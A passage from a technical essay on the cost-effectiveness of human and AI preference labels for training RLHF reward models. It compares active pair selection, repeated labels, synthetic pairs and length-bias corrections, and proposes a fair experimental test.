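The reward gap grows like log n, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that log M fitted its own data almost as well as √log M. So returns diminish quickly in both cases, and the online method's advantage is a steeper slope. The proof of the √log M law doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover adaptive collection.

However, a steeper slope does not necessarily lead to a thousandfold saving. Suppose the gold reward is proportional to √log M for both methods, with a larger constant for the online one, set so that 20,000 online labels match 200,000 offline, the measured tenfold saving. A million online labels would then match about 25 million offline, a 25-fold saving. Growth in proportion to log M gives the same answer. The thousandfold figure therefore depends heavily on which curve someone fits.

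### Other tests of pair selection

Choosing pairs by uncertainty had already shown promise when only the reward model was trained and the language model stayed fixed. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reached high performance in this setting with far fewer queries. Its best method randomly drew two reward functions from the reward model's uncertainty distribution and compared the top-ranked response from each.

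Results since then have been mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection when training policies of up to 7 billion parameters with an online version of DPO. Both the random and the active runs used fresh responses from the current policy, so the experiment isolates the choice of what to label. With a strong reward model as judge, win rates for one of the policies were about 50–60% with either method. Active selection also made each training cycle take 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was stability. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness data, random selection lowered the average score on general benchmarks by around 10 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

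Oh and colleagues picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. A large gap can mean that the model is already sure of the answer, so this is not a direct test of DeepMind's rule.

But choosing pairs with large predicted gaps in quality worked well in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine selection methods. Its two new rules favoured such pairs and did better than a rule that picked the most uncertain pair. The resulting datasets matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. The candidate responses came from 30 language models, so some pairs probably differed far more in quality than two responses from a single policy would. That could explain why choosing among pairs helped here but not in the study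 by Oh and colleagues. AI judges supplied the labels in both studies.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested selection rules on simulated robots and other control tasks, with 60 labels per task. They combined each rule with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Choosing the pair on which the model's samples disagreed most, which is close to DeepMind's rule, did not always match random choice. Only information gain did so with all five. It is

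entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

The difference matters because a label on an evenly matched pair is mostly noise. Suppose half the ensemble predicts 40% and half predicts 60% on one pair, while on another the halves predict 79% and 99%. The variance of the predictions is 0.01 for both pairs, but a label is expected to provide 0.03 bits of information on the first pair and 0.09 bits on the second.

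Zhou and Biyik's method for estimating uncertainty had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and usually learned fastest. It also did well with randomly chosen pairs, so better selection can't explain the whole advantage. With labels from real crowdworkers instead of simulated ones, none of the methods predicted the choices well. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the workers had different preferences, which their method was not designed to represent.

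*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used human labels for training, choosing pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. It reports that its method led to better best-of-8 selections than competing rules for choosing pairs, but two reward models, not people, judged the selected responses. There is still no demonstration that choosing pairs greatly reduces the number of labels needed when people provide both the training labels and the final judgments.

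### One label on many pairs, or many labels on few

A developer also has to decide how many people should judge each pair. Suppose the goal is to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer one policy's responses. With a budget of B labels and m labels per pair, the variance of the estimate is

(m × variance between pairs + variance within pairs) / B.

For a fixed number of labels, raising m, the number of labels per pair, increases the variance of the estimate. If the true preference probability averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, the variance is 0.09 between pairs and 0.16 within them. With 50,000 labels on separate pairs, the variance of the estimate is 0.25/50,000. With ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs, it is 1.06/50,000, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 12,000 pairs labeled once each.

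Training a model is a more complicated problem, but the available evidence points the same way. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language-model judges to predict what share of people would prefer each response. They spent 50,000 labels in both of the ways just described. With ten labels per pair, they fine-tuned the judge to write the observed share. With one label per pair, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

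1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the predicted probability that response B wins and y is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. If B truly wins with probability q, the derivative of the average reward with respect to p is 2(q − p), so the best prediction is exactly q. The judge can therefore learn the share of people who prefer B without ever seeing two people judge the same pair.

The table compares both judges with the original model's probabilities, before and after temperature scaling. Agreement is with the majority of ten labels.

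| Method | Agreement, Gemma 2 9B | ECE, Gemma 2 9B | Agreement, Qwen 2.5 7B | ECE, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 80.7% | 0.129 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| 5,000 pairs, ten labels each | 83.1% | 0.097 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| 50,000 pairs, one label each | 87.1% | 0.088 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

More pairs gave better results for both models, but the training method changed along with the data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the labels out. Hou and colleagues found that more questions help a reward model more than extra solutions to the same questions, which independently supports spreading the labels out.

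The temperature-scaling row shows that post-hoc correction can provide some of the same benefit as this kind of training. For Gemma, fitting a single number gave a lower ECE than training on 50,000 labels. But training also improved agreement, which rescaling can't do, and made Gemma's verdicts more consistent. When the two responses swapped places, Gemma gave the same verdict in 89% of cases after training on single labels, compared with 80% both before and after temperature scaling.

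These labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair in the role of a randomly chosen persona. Gemma also did better after training on single labels when tested on 1,000 pairs that three human experts had judged, agreeing with the experts' majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 68.6% for repeated labels. But when the fine-tuning on repeated labels also included written reasoning, agreement rose to 72.5%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

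Repeated labels are still useful for making a test set cleaner and for consistency checks, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a way to find annotators who answer carelessly.

### Using the strength of a preference

Repeated labels also show how strongly people agree, and the ResponseRank method turns this into a training signal. Kaufmann and colleagues sort several comparisons by the strength of the preference and train the reward model to put its score gaps in the same order. Take two comparisons, with unanimous annotators on one and a divided group on the other. Let s₁ be the gap between winner and loser in the unanimous comparison and s₂ the gap in the divided one. The method maximises

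[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] × [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)].

The right-hand factor is the Bradley–Terry probability for the divided comparison. The left-hand factor increases as the gap on the unanimous comparison widens. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 0.5, the product is 0.46. If the reward model swaps these gaps, the product is 0.14. With only one comparison to rank, the formula reduces to the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

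The 30% saving in pairs mentioned earlier came from human labels, with four judgements per pair. Using all the pairs, the method beat standard training by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. Random strength rankings also helped on test pairs from the same dataset, apparently by reducing overfitting, but they didn't help on RewardBench 2. The benchmark gain therefore seems to come from the information about strength.

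Whether this saves money depends on how many judgements per pair the developer would collect anyway. If every pair gets four judgements either way, using 700 pairs instead of 1,000 reduces the total from 4,000 judgements to 2,800. A developer who would otherwise buy one judgement per pair would pay for 2,800 instead of 1,000.

ResponseRank overlaps only a little with probability calibration, because a temperature can't widen one pair's reward gap relative to another's. The developer would still need to fit a temperature afterwards, because the method constrains the order of the gaps more than their absolute size. It also doesn't replace bias correction. If all four annotators like padded answers, they will agree on many pairs that contain one, and the method will treat those preferences as strong.

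### Weighting labels from a small model

Another way to use a small set of human labels is to train a cheap annotator on it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* trains a model of at most 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of the human labels and uses it to label the other pairs. When a larger policy trains on those pairs, each one has the weight

2 × (sigmoid(score gap) − 0.5).

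A gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10. If the annotator is well calibrated, the weight equals the chance that its label is right minus the chance that it is wrong.

The table compares this method with DPO trained on all the human labels. It shows how often a separate reward model rated the trained policy's response higher than that of a policy with only supervised fine-tuning.

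| Dataset | OPT 1.3B, all human labels | OPT 1.3B, 30% of labels | Qwen 2.5 7B, all human labels | Qwen 2.5 7B, 30% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both combined | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The small annotators agreed with the human labels on only 63–69% of the harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, yet, surprisingly, their labels often worked better than the human ones. They may have smoothed out some of the labellers' random mistakes, and the weights reduce the influence of doubtful cases. But the evaluation used a reward model instead of human judgments, and if that model has more in common with the small annotators than with the crowdworkers, the results will favour the small annotators' labels.

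The policies also had different starting points, because supervised fine-tuning used the preferred responses, and the small annotator and the human labellers preferred different ones. If, as the paper's description suggests, each policy was compared with its own starting point, a higher score could partly reflect a weaker start. Each result also comes from a single run.

This method overlaps with probability calibration, since a temperature fitted to the small annotator would change all the weights. A temperature of 2, for example, lowers the weight for a gap of 2 from 0.76 to 0.46. If the small annotator has learned a bias toward longer responses, it will be most confident when one response is much longer, and the method will give those pairs the most weight. Correcting its scores for this bias before it labels any pairs would help keep the bias out of the policy.

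### Making synthetic pairs from embeddings

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) create more training pairs without writing or labelling new text. They work with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent a response. A small network learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct it. They add a little noise to the compressed version before reconstructing it, which gives a new embedding close to the original. They then pair the new embeddings of preferred responses with those of rejected ones, and train a small scoring network on the real and synthetic pairs together.

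One experiment started with 1,000 human-labelled dialogue pairs and added synthetic pairs made by adding noise to compressed embeddings. The resulting reward models each chose the best of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored the choices. The average score rose from 1.43 to 1.86 when synthetic pairs doubled the dataset, and to 2.20 when they increased it eightfold. Generating new responses as text and labelling them with an existing reward model reached 1.93 at the eightfold size and took 13 times as long. Adding noise to the embeddings without compressing them first gave no consistent improvement.

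The amount of noise also matters. Variants made with very little noise were nearly copies of the originals and helped less, but too much noise made them stop resembling real responses. Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps roughly the original score gap if the noise and the reconstruction error are both small. Because the gap is only roughly preserved, a synthetic pair can end up with the wrong label if the original scores were close.

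Synthetic pairs contain no new information about what people want. They mainly train the scoring network to give similar responses similar scores, which should help most when human labels are scarce. In one of the paper's results, fourfold augmentation of 100 human pairs raised the gold reward from 0.68 to 0.93, still far below the 1.43 from 1,000 human pairs. If the reward rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of pairs between those two sizes, augmentation raised it roughly as much as 115 extra human labels would have.

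Humans provided the original labels, but a reward model measured the gain. The synthetic pairs keep any link between length and preference in the originals, so a bias correction would still be needed. Training on eight versions of one person's choice can also make the model more confident than a single judgement justifies, so the scores may need a new temperature.

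## Comparing the cost of labels and calibration

Saving 10,000 labels might be worth $3,000 to one developer and over $100,000 to another, because the price of a human comparison depends on who makes it and how long it takes.

### What people charge for a comparison

The lowest published prices come from crowdwork and small in-house teams. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons of short answers, or $0.30 each. At their reported median wage of $21 an hour, $0.30 pays for 51 seconds of work. Liu and colleagues estimate that the human labels in their curated dataset cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Each label took between 10 seconds and five minutes. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the true cost was probably higher.

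Labels cost more when the worker also has to hold the conversation. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or $1.30 to $1.55 per example for labour alone.

Many papers don't report what they paid for preference labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), whose annotators worked through the data company Scale AI, lists the factors that determine their pay but no amounts. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He adds that vendors often discount the first batches, so the price of a pilot may not hold for a large order.

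Hourly pay and working time give a rough estimate of what a label costs. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took about 57 seconds for a plain judgement, and about six minutes when they then explained their reasoning aloud. Contractors for *WebGPT* (2021) took about ten minutes to compare each pair of answers researched on the web.

Pay varies even more than time. Dagens PS's Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers overall and $111 for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor's stated average had been $86 in January, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* Specialists can earn far more. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* mentions up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour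 to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters offering attorneys $400.

These rates cover all kinds of work, including writing difficult test problems. The table shows what a comparison would cost at the same pay.

| Hourly pay | 57-second judgement | Six minutes, with spoken reasons | Ten-minute comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 (average AI trainer) | $0.49 | $3.10 | $5.17 |
| $111 (Mercor average) | $1.76 | $11.10 | $18.50 |
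| $400 (attorney) | $6.33 | $40.00 | $66.67 |

The buyer pays more than the worker earns. Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and Dagens PS reports that its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. Clients therefore seem to pay roughly a third on top of wages. Careful datasets also need several judgements per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five annotators for each one and kept the three judgements that agreed most. A rough price for a usable pair is

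hourly pay × hours per judgement × judgements per pair × (1 + vendor's margin) / share of pairs kept.

A finished label costs $2.91 at $31 an hour, with 57 seconds per judgement, four judgements per pair, a one-third margin and 90% of pairs kept. The examples below use an illustrative price of $3.

### AI labels

AI labels are far cheaper than human labels, and the gap has widened since 2023. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human labeller and $0.06 with GPT-4. The human price is for reading 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. The AI price covers two calls to GPT-4, one for each order of the summaries. Neither figure includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI labeller.

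In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues paid $0.0102 for a synthetic pair. The price covered a conversation, two candidate responses and 32 judgements by an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each judgement cost about $0.0003, compared with about $0.03 for one of the GPT-4 calls in 2023.

They then compared human and synthetic pairs at equal cost. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first on the preferred responses alone and then with DPO, and had another open model compare the outputs with reference answers. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic pairs did at least as well as human ones, and most of their benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. They also tested human data alone at $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs. On helpfulness, this beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data still did not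 match the best synthetic result. One model's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on $300 worth of human-labelled summaries, and reached 52% only at $13,000.

The comparison is weak evidence about the price of labels alone, because the two sources differ in their text as well as their labels. The human datasets were also very small at the lower budgets, with only 230 pairs for $300. And an AI judge might favour AI-written training data. Two of the paper's authors checked 50 of the judge's verdicts per task and agreed with 66–78% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other.

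Mixing human and synthetic pairs did not help much either. When Banerjee and colleagues spent 95–99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones, the models usually did worse than when the whole budget went to the better source.

Human labels can do more when they guide an AI labeller. Liu and colleagues found that language models shown similar human-checked examples agreed with their final human labels on 93% of objective pairs. People working without AI tools agreed on 81%. The people who made the final labels could consult AI models, though, which may have made agreement easier for the AI labellers. For planning, Liu and colleagues suggest the formula

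cost = $0.50 × human-checked pairs + $0.05 × guided AI labels + $0.01 × automatically filtered pairs.

The prices are only examples. In one illustration, a $50,000 budget is meant to cover 50,000 human-checked pairs, 500,000 AI labels and several million filtered pairs. The first two items already use up the budget, so the filtering would cost tens of thousands of dollars more. One suggested stopping rule is to stop buying data when another million curated pairs adds less than 0.3 benchmark points. At $0.01 a pair, that means paying up to $10,000 for 0.3 points.

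Cheap AI labels are less suitable as anchors because they can be consistent and still share the reward model's bias toward long answers. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a single prompt differed from the majority of its own repeated verdicts about 10% of the time, while human annotators differed from the majority of other people about 35% of the time. But Lambert gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", and noise averages out over a few hundred labels.

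### What a correction costs

A length correction takes seconds of compute, and even methods that retrain the reward model usually need only one or a few extra training runs. Most of the cost is engineering time and anchor labels. Suppose two weeks of an engineer's time costs $10,000 and 500 anchors cost $1,500. That $11,500 would buy about 3,800 training labels. A later policy or a new kind of prompt needs another check, which takes more anchors but much less engineering.

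The largest drawback may be the risk that a correction removes real quality. Suppose a proposed correction has a 70% chance of raising accuracy by 0.5 points and a 30% chance of lowering it by 1 point. A developer who applies it without testing gains 0.05 points on average. With a perfect test, the developer would reject every harmful correction and gain 0.35 points on average. The anchors used for the test would therefore add 0.3 points, although a real test would catch only some of the harmful cases.

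The risk is smaller if the correction changes few decisions, though so is the possible gain. Huang and colleagues found that their length correction reversed fewer pairs when the reward model was less biased.

### Converting a gain into labels

A learning curve can convert a correction's accuracy gain into a label equivalent. If a reward model has D training labels, each doubling adds g points and the correction adds Δ points, then

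label equivalent = D × (2^(Δ/g) − 1).

Filling in this formula with numbers from different papers gives a questionable estimate. The length correction raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points, while in the early summarisation study, each doubling of the data added 1.1 points. On these figures, matching the correction's gain would take 2.8 doublings, or about seven times the data. A developer with 80,000 labels would need about 490,000 more, at a cost of nearly $1.5 million.

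This calculation is invalid because the two gains are in different units. The 1.1-point gain is in agreement with noisy human judgements of summaries, while the 3.11-point gain is on a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning questions, where shorter answers tend to be correct. A point can be much harder to gain on one test than on the other.

The reward models also differ. The summarisation study trained its own models in 2020, while the length correction was tested on 33 public models from 2024, many with a strong preference for long answers. Nobody measured how much doubling the labels would have improved those 33 models.

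Small changes in the inputs also have a large effect, because the ratio is an exponent. If the same developer gained 4.7 points per doubling, one of the steepest slopes in the published curves, the label equivalent of a 3.11-point correction would drop from 490,000 to 47,000. With the original slope and a 1.7-point correction, the largest overall improvement among the RM-Bench results above, the label equivalent would be about 150,000. On tests where more labels make no difference, g is zero and no number of labels can match the correction.

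The two reward models could behave differently even if the label equivalent is valid. Extra labels might improve one model's scoring of legal advice, while a correction removes the other's bias toward long answers. Policies trained on the two models could then be very different, even if the models have the same accuracy.

### Spending the next $1,500

A developer choosing what to buy next needs a much smaller calculation. At $3 each, 500 anchor labels cost $1,500. Suppose the developer already has 80,000 training labels and adds these 500 to them instead. With natural logarithms, the dialogue formula from 2022 gives an accuracy gain of

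0.015 × ln(80,500 / 80,000) = 0.00009,

or about 0.01 percentage points. That is roughly one more correct choice in 10,000 pairs. If the anchors were the only cost of a correction, it would need to gain only slightly more than this to be the better purchase.

This conclusion depends less on the slope than the earlier conversion did. If extra labels were five times as useful as the formula predicts, 500 of them would still add only 0.05 points. However, the correction's gain has to be measured on the same kind of test as the learning curve, and engineering can cost much more than the anchors. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, that a correction needs to break even if it takes $10,000 of engineering and 500 anchors at the same price as the training labels.

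| Training labels already collected | $0.30 per label | $3 per label | $30 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 80,000 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.016 |
| 800,000 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

A developer with 10,000 cheap labels should probably buy more. The correction costs as much as almost 34,000 further labels, so it would have to gain 2.2 points to match them, and few corrections gain that much on a test that doesn't favour them. For a developer with 80,000 labels at $3 each, the correction needs to gain only 0.07 points to match spending the same money on labels.

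A gain this small is hard to confirm, though. Suppose again that the corrected and uncorrected scores disagree on 10% of pairs, and that all 500 anchors go to those pairs. Developers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 1.3 points. Detecting a gain of 0.5 points with the same reliability would take about 3,100 anchors, which would cost $9,400. Developers may therefore have to act on weak evidence, and whether they should depends on how much damage a mistaken correction could do.

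Developers can also keep buying labels, while a given correction works only once. Suppose removing a length bias gains 0.5 points. By the dialogue formula, a developer who has 80,000 labels would need about 32,000 more, costing $95,000, for the same gain. Spending more on the correction would then add nothing, but another $1.5 million spent on labels would add about 3 points if the formula held that far. So a correction can be by far the better use of the next few thousand dollars and still contribute less than labels to a large project.

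### How strong the evidence is

The most reliable evidence about a correction comes from experiments that use the same data and model with and without it. CHARM's control is a good example because it gave the uncorrected model the same extra training on the same pairs. These experiments measure a correction's effect, but usually with only one amount of training data, so they can't show how many labels it would take to get the same effect.

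Label-saving curves express an improvement in terms of labels saved. For instance, the tenfold saving from online collection comes from comparing two curves measured with the same simulated labeller and test prompts. But these curves mostly compare ways of collecting labels, so using their slopes to convert a bias correction's gain into labels requires assuming that the gain means the same thing on that test as a gain from more labels.

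Conversions that take the correction's gain from one paper and the learning curve from another are the weakest evidence. They can help in choosing which experiments to run, but they shouldn't determine a budget. In all of these comparisons, results judged by people deserve more weight than results from a benchmark or another reward model, especially when that benchmark or model may share the bias in question.

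No published study appears to have varied both the number of labels and a post-hoc correction on the same preference dataset, though some come close. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between correct answers and human preferences over AI outputs. Its method learns which kind of data to collect to estimate statistical quantities precisely, but the paper does not compare buying labels with correcting a reward model. Li and colleagues, who study language-model judges, compare temperature scaling with training on 50,000 labels, but do not apply scaling to judges trained on different numbers of labels. Banerjee and colleagues match budgets carefully, but compare only sources of training data.

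### A fair test

A fair test would evaluate each correction at each number of labels. Researchers would shuffle 80,000 labelled pairs and train reward models on the first 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and all 80,000, with several training runs for each size. They would evaluate every model with its original scores, with a fitted temperature and with a bias correction. The anchors used to fit or choose a correction would have to be separate from the final test.

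To account for the cost of the correction, the comparison should also include an uncorrected model with the same budget spent on training labels. If a correction uses 500 anchors and $10,000 of engineering, this model should train on those 500 labels and the roughly 3,300 more that $10,000 would buy.

The test needs fresh human labels, and the researchers should report results separately for pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that the longer response won in 58% of its data, so a model can raise its accuracy by favouring length. Suppose a biased model is right on 85% of the pairs where the longer response won and 55% of the others, which gives it an overall accuracy of 72.4%. An unbiased model that is right on 71% of both groups has a lower overall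 accuracy, even though the biased model averages only 70% across the two groups. Some of the human preference for longer answers may be justified, so the overall figure is still worth reporting.

The researchers would then train the same starting policy with each reward model, using the same algorithm and putting the same effort into choosing the KL budget. Comparing the reward models' accuracy can't replace this step. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models for summarisation on AI labels from different prompts. One was 77.9% accurate and the other 74.2%, yet people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate one 59% of the time.

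People should also judge the final policies. Lee and colleagues found that their RLHF policy beat its starting point 73% of the time, but only 61% after adjusting for length. A fair test should report the win rate both with and without this adjustment.

Simulated labels could support a cheap pilot, but they need realistic errors. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on human preferences eventually got worse as optimisation continued. This decline did not appear with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, but it did when they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A pilot with overly clean labels could therefore fail to show the decline that a bias correction should prevent.

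Judging the policies precisely is expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for human evaluation of one model on 805 prompts, which gave a standard error of about 1.7 points. Directly comparing a corrected policy with an uncorrected one would take about 4,900 judgements for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split. Making this comparison at all four dataset sizes would cost about $5,900 in total at $0.30 per judgement, or $59,000 at $3.

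The researchers could summarise the reward-model results with

accuracy = a + b × log₂(D / 10,000) + C × [c + d × log₂(D / 10,000)],

where C is 1 for corrected scores and 0 otherwise. The gain from the correction is c at 10,000 labels and changes by d with each doubling. A negative d would mean that extra labels fix some of the same errors. A positive d is also possible, for example if more labels teach the reward model a bias that all the labellers share, leaving more for the correction to remove.

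Suppose each doubling adds 1 point without the correction, c is 1.0 and d is −0.2. At 10,000 labels, the correction gains 1.0 points, as much as another 10,000 labels would add. At 80,000 labels, it gains only 0.4 points, but matching that would take about 26,000 more labels. The correction replaces more labels at the larger size, despite its smaller gain, because each additional label adds less there.

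At $3 each, the 80,000 training labels would cost $240,000, far more than the rest of the human work. Researchers could avoid most of this cost by using an existing human-labelled dataset such as HH-RLHF and paying only for anchors, test labels and policy judgements. But the responses in such a dataset come from older models, so the result might not apply to labels collected on a current policy's own responses.
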